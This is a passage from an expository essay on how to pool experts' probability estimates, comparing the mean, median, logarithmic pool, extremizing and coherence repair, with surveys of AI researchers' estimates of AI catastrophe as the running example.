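Elkin and Pettigrew call this the Diversity Prediction Theorem and illustrate it with a contest to guess the weight of a marrow. The guesses are 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and the true weight is 91. The squared error of the mean guess is 21.8, while the average squared error of the three guesses is 31.3. However, two of the three guesses are closer to the true weight than the mean is.

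The panel's mean doesn't beat every expert either. A, B and C score better if there is no catastrophe, and D and E score better if there is one. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the standard deviation was 23 points, so the mean is guaranteed to score 0.053 better, on average, than a respondent chosen at random. But the mean was 16.2% and 53% of respondents answered less than 10%, so more than half of them will score better than the mean if there is no catastrophe.

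Disagreement increases the gain from averaging because it makes the panelists' average score worse, not because it makes the mean more accurate. If all five panelists had said 19.2%, the mean would have had the same scores and the gain would have been zero.

Elkin and Pettigrew prove that the unweighted mean is the only rule that always beats a randomly chosen person in this way. Their proof allows the true value to be any number, as it could be for a weight or a date. A yes/no outcome can only be 0 or 1, so numbers other than the mean can also beat the experts' average score whether or not catastrophe comes. For the panel, any number from 15.1% to 32.6% does so. The median and the logarithmic pool fall below that range and score about 0.9 if catastrophe comes.

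### What every expert would expect to be better

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, argues for weighted means in a different way, by asking how accurate the experts themselves expect each pooled number to be. An expert with credence *p* expects a pooled probability *x* to have a Brier score of

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *x*, so experts expect a number to do worse the further it is from their own credence. A measure of accuracy under which people always expect their own credence to do best is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

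Pettigrew's argument has three premises. The first is that a group's probabilities represent the world, that their value as a representation is their accuracy, and that all members measure accuracy with the same strictly proper scoring rule, adding up the scores for different propositions. The second is that if every member expects one set of probabilities to be more accurate than another, the other set can't be the group's opinion. The third is the theorem that, for any set of probabilities that isn't a weighted mean of the members' probabilities, there is a weighted mean that every member expects to be more accurate, and that the members never all expect the same alternative to be more accurate than a weighted mean.

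Suppose three climate scientists give probabilities of 20%, 40% and 50% to a large rise in sea level, and someone reports the group's credence as 10%. All three would expect 20% to be more accurate than 10%. Pettigrew does not require the group to share every opinion its members share. For example, all three scientists deny that the probability is 21%, but 21% would still be an acceptable credence for the group.

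The theorem can be explained geometrically by treating each expert's probabilities as the coordinates of a point. The weighted means of two experts' points fill the line segment between them, and those of three usually fill a triangle. Moving from any point outside this region to the nearest point inside it brings you closer to every expert. From a point inside, any move takes you further from at least one of them. Under the Brier score, being closer to an expert means having a better expected score by that expert's probabilities. Other strictly proper scores use a different measure of distance, but the argument still works.

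This counts against the logarithmic pool in the example of the optimist, who gave each of two steps towards catastrophe 10%, and the pessimist, who gave each 90%. Both gave 9% to systems having harmful goals but being stopped, and 9% to systems lacking harmful goals but not being stopped. The logarithmic pool gave 25% to each of the four combinations. The nearest weighted mean of the experts' probabilities gives 41% to both steps happening, 41% to neither and 9% to each of the others. Both experts expect its total Brier score over the four combinations to be 0.10 better than the logarithmic pool's. The logarithmic pool also fails when it gives 17.5% for a catastrophe that both experts put at 20%, but the expected improvement from switching to a weighted mean is then only about 0.001. Both failures count the same under Pettigrew's second premise, however small the improvement.

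An obvious reply is that the logarithmic pool kept the two steps independent, as both experts thought they were. Pettigrew answers that independence in a person's credences isn't the same as a judgment that two things are unrelated. Someone who is unsure which expert is right, for example, can give a 41% probability to both steps happening together while believing that neither affects the other. Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler argue that a group exposes itself to a sure loss if its pool doesn't preserve independence. The optimist and the pessimist might pay 41 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if both steps happen, because that is their pooled probability, and sell the same bet for 25 cents, because they consider the steps independent. They would lose 16 cents whatever happened. Pettigrew replies that the group has no reason to consider 25 cents a fair price, which seems right if the linear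 pool is its opinion.

The second premise has a practical counterpart. If everyone in a group has the same values and expects one policy to do more good than another, it would be strange for the group to prefer the other. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Philippe Mongin showing that only linear pools guarantee that the group won't. The guarantee fails if people's values differ. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two friends both want to see a film, one because he expects a nature documentary and the other because he expects a heist. Each would hate the other kind of film. Once they average their credences, each kind has a 50% chance, and the group would rather stay at home. Similarly, a group whose members all support an AI policy, but for incompatible reasons, could end up rejecting it.

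### What the argument leaves open

For a single yes/no question, the argument rules out very little. Every number from 0.1% to 70% is a weighted mean of the panel's answers. Giving C all the weight produces the median, and giving C 94% and B 6% produces the logarithmic pool's 4.8%. Nobody would choose those weights in advance, but Pettigrew only requires that some such weights exist, and says they need not have any natural interpretation. A journalist therefore can't use the argument to choose between reporting 5% and 19.2%.

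Pettigrew's argument does rule out numbers outside the experts' range, which the multiplicative pool often gives. Two experts who each say 20% on the basis of separate evidence may together have evidence that supports 36%. Both expect 20% to be more accurate than 36%, but only because neither has seen the other's evidence. Pettigrew accepts this limit and illustrates it with two historians working in different archives. Each finds one of two documents that would together prove a controversial theory, and each doubts that the other has found anything. A summary of their opinions should give the theory a low probability even though their combined evidence supports a high one, and Pettigrew's argument applies only to summaries of opinions.

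Elkin and Pettigrew say that the requirement matters most when the members must be able to endorse the number. In a lawsuit over what a company believed, its executives could fairly object to the credence attributed to the company if they all expected a different one to be more accurate. A headline about what AI researchers think similarly attributes an opinion to them.

The requirement is harder to accept when people know about different things. Suppose an AI researcher gives an AI catastrophe 1% and a nuclear war 20%, while a nuclear strategist gives them 50% and 30%. An organizer might trust each of them in their own field and report 1% and 30%. This isn't a weighted mean, because it uses different weights for the two questions. By their own credences, both experts expect 3.0% and 20.4% to have a better total score. But if they recognized each other's expertise, they would probably change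 those credences and might prefer the organizer's numbers. It seems odd to reject a sensible division of labour because of expectations the experts formed without taking each other's expertise into account.

The weights also have to change as evidence arrives if the group is to update by Bayes' rule. Julia Staffel objects that these changes can be too drastic. Suppose two pollsters with equally good records give an event 80% and 20%, and it happens. Their weights go from one half each to 80% and 20% after a single forecast. Pettigrew replies that one result in the other direction would restore the balance, and that credences about a trick coin behave the same way. If the coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, and 1,000 tosses have split evenly, one more head raises the credence that the chance is 80% from one half to 80%. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because one of the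 two hypotheses about the coin must be true, while both pollsters may be partly right.

In *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, Kinney (2021) accepts that only accuracy matters but denies that this supports averaging credences. Where possible, Kinney would instead combine the statistical models behind the credences by stacking, a machine-learning technique that chooses a combination of models for its predictive accuracy. Stacking can work well even if every model is highly inaccurate. But it needs explicit models and data to test them on, and most people who answer a p(doom) survey have neither.

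Organizers could also learn the weights from experience. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a method for doing this with the logarithmic pool. As questions resolve, the method's average shortfall against the best fixed weights in hindsight shrinks towards zero. The method assumes that the experts are calibrated, because otherwise one very confident mistake could produce a loss too large for all the later questions to offset. Nobody can learn weights for human extinction this way, because it can happen only once.

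### A different pool for each score

The mean's constant gain of 0.070 depends on using the Brier score. The log score, another common measure, penalizes a forecaster by the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The table shows how much each pooled number improves on the panel's average score.

| | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
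| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, 19.2% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 1.646 |
| Median, 5% | 0.104 | −0.180 | 0.247 | 0.299 |
| Logarithmic pool, 4.8% | 0.104 | −0.185 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, for a yes/no question, every continuous proper scoring rule has exactly one pooling rule that gives the same gain over a random expert whichever answer is correct. That gain is also the largest that any pooling rule can guarantee. For the Brier score the rule is the linear pool, and for the log score it is the logarithmic pool.

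The match depends on how much a forecaster's penalty changes with the outcome. If a forecaster gives "yes" probability *p*, the penalty for "no" minus the penalty for "yes" is *p*² − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − 1, under the Brier score. Under the log score, it is the log-odds of *p*. The matching pool gives the probability whose difference equals the average of the experts' differences. Averaging 2*p* − 1 gives the mean of the experts' probabilities, and averaging log-odds gives the logarithmic pool.

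Neyman and Roughgarden also describe a forecaster who is paid according to a scoring rule and pays each expert a share of what that expert's own forecast would earn under the same rule. A forecaster who reports the matching pool is guaranteed a profit whenever the experts disagree. The experts could take that profit by agreeing beforehand to report the pooled number. If a survey paid the panelists by the Brier score, all five could report 19.2% and reduce their total penalty by 0.35 whatever happened, and the organizer would not learn that they had disagreed.

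This result seems to conflict with Sarah Moss's 2011 argument, which derives the linear pool from any strictly proper scoring rule. Moss calculates how inaccurate each expert expects a pooled number to be, averages those expectations, and chooses the number with the lowest average. This method gives 19.2% for the panel even under the log score. Neyman and Roughgarden instead choose the number that, if correct, would make the experts' answers least inaccurate on average. They therefore take expectations using the pooled credence, while Moss uses the experts' credences. Pettigrew objects that Moss assumes what needs proving, because averaging the experts' expectations arithmetically is already a kind of linear pooling. His own argument avoids this by using only comparisons on which all the experts agree.

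Philosophers don't agree on a single measure of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two arguments that single out the Brier score and another that allows a family of strictly proper scores. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, doubt that someone who values only accuracy has to use a strictly proper score at all. Without a strictly proper score, the case for averaging is considerably weaker. If the penalty is the distance between the probability and the outcome, the mean is expected to do no better than an expert picked at random. A, B, C and D would also each expect an answer of 0% to do better than their own.

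Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of score as a judgment about which differences between probabilities matter. If Expert A's answer changes from 0.1% to 0.001% and a catastrophe occurs, A's Brier score worsens by only 0.002, but A's log score worsens by 4.6. People who disagree about how to treat very small probabilities will therefore still disagree, but about which score to use instead of which pooling rule.

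### When nobody is left to keep score

When a question resolves, researchers can measure accuracy instead of relying on what experts expect. Nobody could calculate a Brier score after human extinction, but the theorems don't require anyone to, because a credence can be close to or far from the truth whether or not someone checks. Elkin and Pettigrew list the first year without humans among the quantities people might estimate and score.

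However, scores can't give people an incentive to be honest about extinction, because someone has to survive to record them. A forecast of 0% will therefore always get the best recorded score, whatever the real risk was. Survivors would also find that A had beaten the rest of the panel and that the logarithmic pool had beaten the mean, but they would learn very little about which rule was better. People might still be alive to record permanent disempowerment, but the survey's general question has no deadline, so "no catastrophe" never becomes a final result.

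Expected accuracy is therefore always relative to somebody's credences. When all the experts expect one number to be more accurate than another, that expectation follows from their opinions and isn't evidence that those opinions are any good.

Any proper score can be read as the total loss from mistakes over many decisions that people make before the outcome, each of which requires action once the risk passes some threshold. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%. The log score gives about as much weight to thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as to those between 10% and 50%, while the Brier score gives the higher range about 44 times as much weight as the lower one. Someone who has to decide whether a small risk of extinction is acceptable therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, and with it the logarithmic pool. For this panel, though, the choice of pool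 would change a decision only if the threshold for action lay between 4.8% and 19.2%.

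## Which rule has forecast best on questions that resolved?

The logarithmic pool has usually forecast resolved questions slightly better than the mean, with the median in between. Most of the evidence for that ranking dates from 2021 or earlier, and newer tests support it less clearly.

Much of the early evidence comes from a research team that competed against others to forecast world events. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, asked more than 2,000 people dozens of questions each about international politics, such as who would win an election in Russia. The method with the lowest Brier scores took a weighted mean of the forecasts and then pushed it away from 50%. The median came a close second. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled forecasts by more than 1,300 people on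 69 geopolitical events. Their best rule averaged the log-odds and then pushed the result away from 50%. Without that adjustment, averaging log-odds still beat both the mean and the median.

In 2021 a forum user ran a similar comparison on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. A typical question had about 80 forecasters. Lower scores are better in every column.

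| | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, equal weights | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |

The logarithmic pool has the best score in every column, but switching to it from the mean improves the Brier score by only 0.008. Keeping the mean and giving recent forecasts more weight improves it by 0.016. Weighting by recency doesn't help with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who all answered within three weeks of one another, but it matters more when pooling published estimates from different years.

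The plain geometric mean of the probabilities did slightly better still, with an unweighted Brier score of 0.128. This is the incoherent rule that skips the rescaling, so it pulls forecasts down. The analyst had included it because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. A rule can apparently score best on a test like this by cancelling out the forecasters' bias, and it would lose that advantage with forecasters who had a different bias.

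### Newer tests

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of human forecasting tournaments, again found that the median generally beat the mean. It used the first thirty forecasts on each question and included only questions where those thirty arrived within two weeks. The comparison didn't include the logarithmic pool.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested both rules on language models rather than people. They used forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects real forecasting questions and scores the answers as the questions resolve. The forecasts date from July 2024 to June 2026, and the last questions resolved in September 2026. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, found the best forecaster in each, and checked how often two weaker models together could match it. The table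 covers 1,121 pairs.

| | Matched or beat the best model | Came within 5% of its Brier score, or beat it | Did at least as well as both members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Probabilities with learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds with learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the two rules forecast almost equally well. Learning the weights from half of the data made a much bigger difference, and pooling on the probability scale then forecast much better than the other rule on the remaining half.

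That result doesn't quite show that linear pooling is better, though, because the learned weights didn't have to sum to one. The linear rule could therefore scale every forecast down if the models predicted yes too often, while the log-odds version could only move forecasts toward or away from 50%. The random split may also have made the learned rules look better than they are, because parts of the same question could end up in both halves. Peng and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Igor Douven, in which learned rules beat the classical ones on forecasts by fifteen language models.

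Simulations can favour the logarithmic pool more strongly. In *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) combined partial information about simulated geological structures. Log-linear pooling, the family that includes the logarithmic pool, predicted best, and linear pooling predicted worst. But each source described part of the same object, so the mixture reading, which suits the mean, didn't apply. Allard and colleagues say that no single method is accurate in all circumstances.

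### Why push a forecast away from 50%?

The push that helped in the early studies is called extremizing. It multiplies the log-odds of a pooled probability *p* by a factor *a* greater than one:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p'=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With a factor of 2, for example, 70% becomes 84% and 30% becomes 16%, while 50% stays where it is.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the need for this adjustment to noise and missing information. Noise biases the mean near the ends of the scale. If the best available estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upward by only one point but downward by much more, so the mean ends up too low. The median avoids this problem, and averaging log-odds arguably does too.

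Missing information affects all three rules. People who know they haven't seen all the evidence sensibly give probabilities closer to 50%. If several people say 60%, each for a different reason, their combined evidence may support a much higher figure. In the model that Baron and colleagues use, forecasters multiply the log-odds their own evidence suggests by some fraction *c*, which moves their answers toward 50%. The analyst can undo this by multiplying the log-odds by 1/*c*.

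They then took 80 two-option questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, divided forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question, and looked for the best factors.

| | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

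The non-experts needed larger factors, as expected if they were holding back more. Three of the four Brier scores improve by more than the widest gap between Brier scores in the Metaculus table, and the non-experts' mean goes from worst to best. However, the factors are the ones that worked best on these same questions. Baron and colleagues had also left out a question they thought was misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most harm on questions like that. In later research they found cases where the best factor was below one, presumably because the forecasts were too extreme to begin with.

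In one analysis of Metaculus questions, extremizing the unweighted logarithmic pool by a factor of 2.5 worsened its Brier score from 0.130 to 0.131 and its log score from 0.409 to 0.430. In a later analysis of 899 questions, a factor of 1.5 improved the Brier score from 0.130 to 0.126 and the log score from 0.410 to 0.391, but the analyst had picked 1.5 because it worked well on those questions. The earlier analyst suspected that extremizing was mostly correcting for underconfidence among Metaculus users before 2020, which they had since reduced on their own.

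### A factor that doesn't come from past questions

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) use theory to derive the factor with the best worst-case performance when the analyst knows the experts' shared prior but not how much their information overlaps.

If five experts all have the same information, their average is already right, and the factor should be 1. If each holds a separate fifth of the information, the average moves only a fifth as far from the prior as it should, and the factor should be 5. A factor of 5/3 is the best compromise between these extremes. It moves the forecast two thirds too far in the first case and leaves it two thirds short in the second. In both cases, it removes 5/9 of the squared error that the prior alone would leave.

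Neyman and Roughgarden then allow experts' information to overlap in any way, provided that additional information has diminishing returns. Without some such condition, no rule can guarantee an improvement over the prior. For example, if two experts each see one of two coin tosses and are asked whether the tosses match, both will say 50%, although together they know the answer. With the condition, the plain average of five estimates achieves at least 34% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the information could expect. Extremizing raises this guarantee to 41%. The extremizing factor they recommend depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73, as that number grows.

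Their theorem concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth, so applying it to log-odds is an extrapolation. Its adjustment also moves the average away from the prior rather than from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) likewise describes moving away from a prior as the more precise form of extremizing. On the 899 Metaculus questions, 36% of which resolved yes, using the theoretical factor to move the average away from 36% instead of 50% improved the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.120. But the analyst knew the 36% figure only after the questions had resolved.

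### Extremizing the panel

The panel's logarithmic pool is 4.8%, or log-odds of −3.00. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives −4.50, a probability of 1.1%. The table shows the results of applying the same factor to other starting values.

| Move away from | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 36% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 10% |

The 1.1% deserves little trust. Averaging log-odds has already dealt with noise at the ends of the scale, so the figure is justified only if the panelists moved their answers toward 50% out of caution. That would mean Expert A's evidence pointed to about 0.003% and A raised the answer to 0.1%. This is possible, but people who feel ignorant about human extinction probably don't default to 50%. If they default to something like 1%, correcting for their caution doubles the pooled estimate instead of cutting it by three quarters.

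The size of the factor is just as doubtful. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) model forecasters whose sources partly overlap. The more the sources overlap, the less reason there is to extremize. Ungar and colleagues note that if everyone gives the same forecast, the best factor may be 1. With a shared prior of 50%, fully separate evidence and accurate reporting, the right factor for five experts would be 5, which is the same as multiplying their odds together. If the evidence were separate but each panelist had overstated their log-odds by a factor of 3.3, the right factor would be 1.5, extending a result that Tammet and colleagues give for two sources. There is no reason to think these conditions describe people answering a question about AI catastrophe.

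### How much carries over to AI catastrophe

The questions in the first year of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for an average of 56 days, so researchers could soon check whether the forecasters were underconfident and correct for it. Researchers have no outcomes to check forecasts of AI catastrophe against, so they can't tell whether someone who puts the chance at 5% is underconfident, overconfident or neither.

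The contests also provide little evidence about how well a rule handles wide disagreements. If five experts answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the mean is 23% and the logarithmic pool is 21%, but the panel's mean and logarithmic pool differ by 14 points. A good record on questions with such narrow disagreement doesn't show whether a rule handles the panel's answers sensibly. Average Brier scores also reveal little about accuracy at very low probabilities. When the answer is no, the scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by only about 0.0001.

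No forecast in the Metaculus analyses was below 1% or above 99%, so they didn't test the logarithmic pool on the very small answers where it works least well. Under the same limits, Expert A's 0.1% would count as 1%, and the panel's pool would be 7.3% instead of 4.8%. The good results on Metaculus therefore support the logarithmic pool with a 1% floor on answers, whereas the 4.8% figure comes from a pool without one.

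Testing small probabilities reliably would take many questions. Suppose one rule gives the correct probability, 4.8%, for each of a set of unrelated events, and another gives 1.1%. It would take more than 500 such events for the expected difference in their Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. One reader of the first Metaculus analysis suggested repeating it using only the questions where forecasts varied most. That would be a more relevant test for AI catastrophe, but the forecasts still couldn't go below 1%.

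## What if an expert's own answers are inconsistent?

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a higher probability to AI causing human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment in one particular way than to AI causing either outcome in any way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their answers to three versions of the question.

| What causes the extinction | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
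| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The third version adds a deadline, which can only lower the probability, and its mean is lower. The second version names one cause among several, so its answers should be no higher than those to the first. Instead, its mean is 3.2 points higher, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% for the second version and 15.7% for the first.

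Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The researchers assigned the versions at random, though, so the groups should have held similar opinions. If everyone would have rated the narrower event no more likely than the broader one, only chance could have made the second group's mean and median higher. Some people's answers seem to have depended on which version they got. But some may have read the second version as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans lose control of AI, in which case a higher answer is consistent.

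Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, combines the versions by reasoning that a risk is at least as large as any part of it. If researchers put 5% on extinction within 100 years, they should put at least 5% on extinction at any time. That is sound, but the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version would raise the figure for the general question to at least 10%, twice the median among the people who answered it. There is no standard way to settle this. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, finds few proposals for pooling probabilities from people who assessed different claims, and argues that four of them don't work.

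### Two answers from the same person

The survey also asked every respondent to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.6% across the three extinction questions. At least 2,563 of the 2,778 respondents must have answered both this question and an extinction question, so the same people gave extinction several points more, on average, than they gave all extremely bad outcomes.

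This is a stronger sign of inconsistency than the gap between the randomly assigned groups. Answering this way is coherent only for someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction if machines never reach that level than if they do, which would be a strange view. The format may be partly to blame, because a person filling in a single box doesn't see how much probability is left for the good outcomes, as they would when dividing 100% among five outcomes.

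Wording affects the survey's dates even more. The pooled forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it doesn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers possible explanations without choosing one. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about four particular jobs, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

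Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of a milestone, and others gave its probability by a fixed year. Someone who answers 2045 to the first question should answer 50% when asked about 2045. Yet for machines that can do every task, the first format gave a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, calls the two formats logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, finds that respondents didn't treat them that way, and averages over both. The 2023 survey also combined them, so a different split of respondents between the formats would have changed its date of 2047.

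The effect of wording is harder to isolate when the audience changes too. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between their Harvard audience and the researchers partly to who chose to attend. They also mention the added words about companies going unimpeded and the use of ranges instead of a box where respondents could enter any number.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a survey of the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that 912 college graduates, answering in percentages, gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million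 for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The often-quoted drop by a factor of 750,000 is for extinction from any cause, and for AI the factor is 600,000. The follow-up changed both the answer format, to "1 in X", and the examples, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from each. Neither version is obviously neutral, because a box for percentages encourages people to answer in whole numbers between 0 and 100, while a list that runs down to a newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president encourages them to give very small numbers.

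Grace doubts that the effect undermines the researchers' 5%. A respondent who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered well above 10%, and they were not plausibly trying to express tiny probabilities. Grace adds that if a few examples of rare events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. These are good reasons to believe that the median researcher's estimate is not one in a million, but as Grace acknowledges, they are much weaker evidence about the people who typed 0% or 1%.

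The logarithmic pool is sensitive to experts who give very small probabilities, and researchers have little evidence on how best to ask for such probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that most evidence about forecasting comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%.

### Moving answers to the nearest coherent ones

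Suppose an expert gives catastrophe 20% and no catastrophe 90%. These sum to 110%, so at least one of them has to change. One approach is to find the coherent pair closest to what the expert said. If *x* is the repaired probability of catastrophe, the repaired probability of no catastrophe is 1 − *x*, and the squared distance from the original answers is

$$(x-0.2)^2+\big((1-x)-0.9\big)^2=(x-0.2)^2+(x-0.1)^2$$

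This is smallest at *x* = 15%, halfway between the 20% that the expert stated and the 10% implied by the other answer. The repaired pair is 15% and 85%. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, gives the general formula for *m* outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The least-squares repair adds the same amount to every answer:

$$p_j' = p_j+\frac{1-(p_1+\dots+p_m)}{m}$$

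A second repair divides each answer by the sum of the answers, which gives 18.2% and 81.8%. It is also a nearest-point method, but it measures distance by generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory that depends on ratios between probabilities.

Answers are also incoherent if they give a category a lower probability than something it includes. If someone gives extinction 10% but gives 5% to a wider category of catastrophe that includes extinction, the wider category has to rise, extinction has to fall, or both. Least squares moves them by equal amounts, to 7.5%. The survey's medians are 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question, and the same calculation would replace both with 7.5%.

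The main argument for this kind of repair is that it always improves accuracy. Changing 20% and 90% to 15% and 85% improves the total Brier score from 1.450 to 1.445 if catastrophe happens, and from 0.050 to 0.045 if it doesn't. Pettigrew cites a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues showing that the nearest coherent answers are more accurate than the incoherent ones in every possible case, provided that the measure of distance matches the measure of accuracy. By the Brier score, only values between about 14.9% and 15.8% beat the original pair whether or not catastrophe happens. The 18.2% from rescaling falls outside that range, but it does beat the original pair in both cases on the score that matches its own measure of distance.

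The guarantee covers only the total score. Lowering 20% to 15%, for example, makes that answer worse if catastrophe happens. The improvement is also tiny compared with how much the experts' scores could differ, because a repair removes only the contradiction and leaves any other error unchanged.

Least squares can turn a small probability into zero. Suppose an expert gives extinction 1%, disempowerment without extinction 30%, and neither 90%. The total is 121%, and subtracting seven points from each answer would make extinction −6%, so the nearest coherent answers are 0%, 20% and 80%. An expert who thought extinction possible now appears to rule it out, and the logarithmic pool would then give it 0% whatever the other experts said. Rescaling the answers to total 100% would instead give extinction 0.8%.

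### Repair first or pool first?

In Pettigrew's example, two influenza experts, Amira and Benito, estimate the probability that the next pandemic will come in a particular year. Amira gives 50% for yes and 10% for no, and Benito gives 20% for yes and 60% for no. An analyst could repair each expert's answers and then pool them, or pool the raw answers and then repair the result. With equal weights, the probability of yes is as follows.

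| Pooling rule | Repair | Repair first | Pool first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Least squares | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | Rescaling | 54.2% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | Least squares | 50% | 56.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | Rescaling | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The order of pooling and repair doesn't matter when the mean is paired with least squares or the logarithmic pool is paired with rescaling. It matters in the third row because the logarithmic pool already rescales the probabilities, so pooling first leaves nothing for least squares to repair.

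Osherson and Vardi also proposed a one-step method in 2006, which Predd and colleagues developed in 2008. It finds the single coherent set of probabilities with the smallest average squared distance from everyone's answers. For Amira and Benito this is again 50%. Pettigrew proves that within a broad family of distance measures, called additive Bregman divergences, least squares is the only one for which the one-step method and both orders agree with the mean. Generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only one for which they agree with the logarithmic pool. This matches the earlier pairing of the mean with the Brier score and the logarithmic pool with the log score. The second pairing is more fragile, though, because this divergence depends on which set of probabilities comes first. If the two sets are swapped, the one-step method gives a rescaled mean instead of the logarithmic pool.

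Pettigrew wants the methods to agree because otherwise an analyst has to choose among several results with no principled way to justify the choice. Someone could object that repairing first is better because there is little value in averaging defective opinions. Pettigrew answers that a person can accept that incoherent opinions are worth less and still pool before repairing. Agreement is also useful in practice because anyone who has only the published means can repair those and get the same result as an analyst who has every respondent's answers.

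This shortcut can fail for the answers that matter most in surveys about AI catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives extinction 10% and the wider category 5%, and another gives them 5% and 25%. The means, 7.5% and 15%, don't contradict each other, so an analyst who pools first would change nothing, and the first expert's inconsistency would still affect the result. Repairing that expert's answers before pooling gives means of 6.25% and 16.25%. The shortcut can also fail when least squares pushes an answer down to zero, as with the expert whose answers summed to 121%.

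Osherson and Vardi's method gives every expert equal weight. An organizer might instead give more weight to experts whose answers need the least correction, because careful people may be both more consistent and more accurate. This could make sense if everyone answered dozens of related questions, but a single p(doom) answer can't be inconsistent with anything. Even an expert who gives catastrophe 0% and no catastrophe 100% is coherent. Pooling can also produce incoherent probabilities when every expert is coherent. For example, the median probabilities of three outcomes may not add up to 100%.

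### Is a repaired number still the expert's opinion?

Pettigrew defends repair by appealing to minimal mutilation, the principle that one should change a flawed set of credences as little as possible to remove the flaw. He assumes that the numbers are people's real credences, but survey answers are only reports of credences. The respondent who gave extinction 10% and the wider category 5% may have misread one question, may have no settled opinion about either, or may really hold inconsistent credences.

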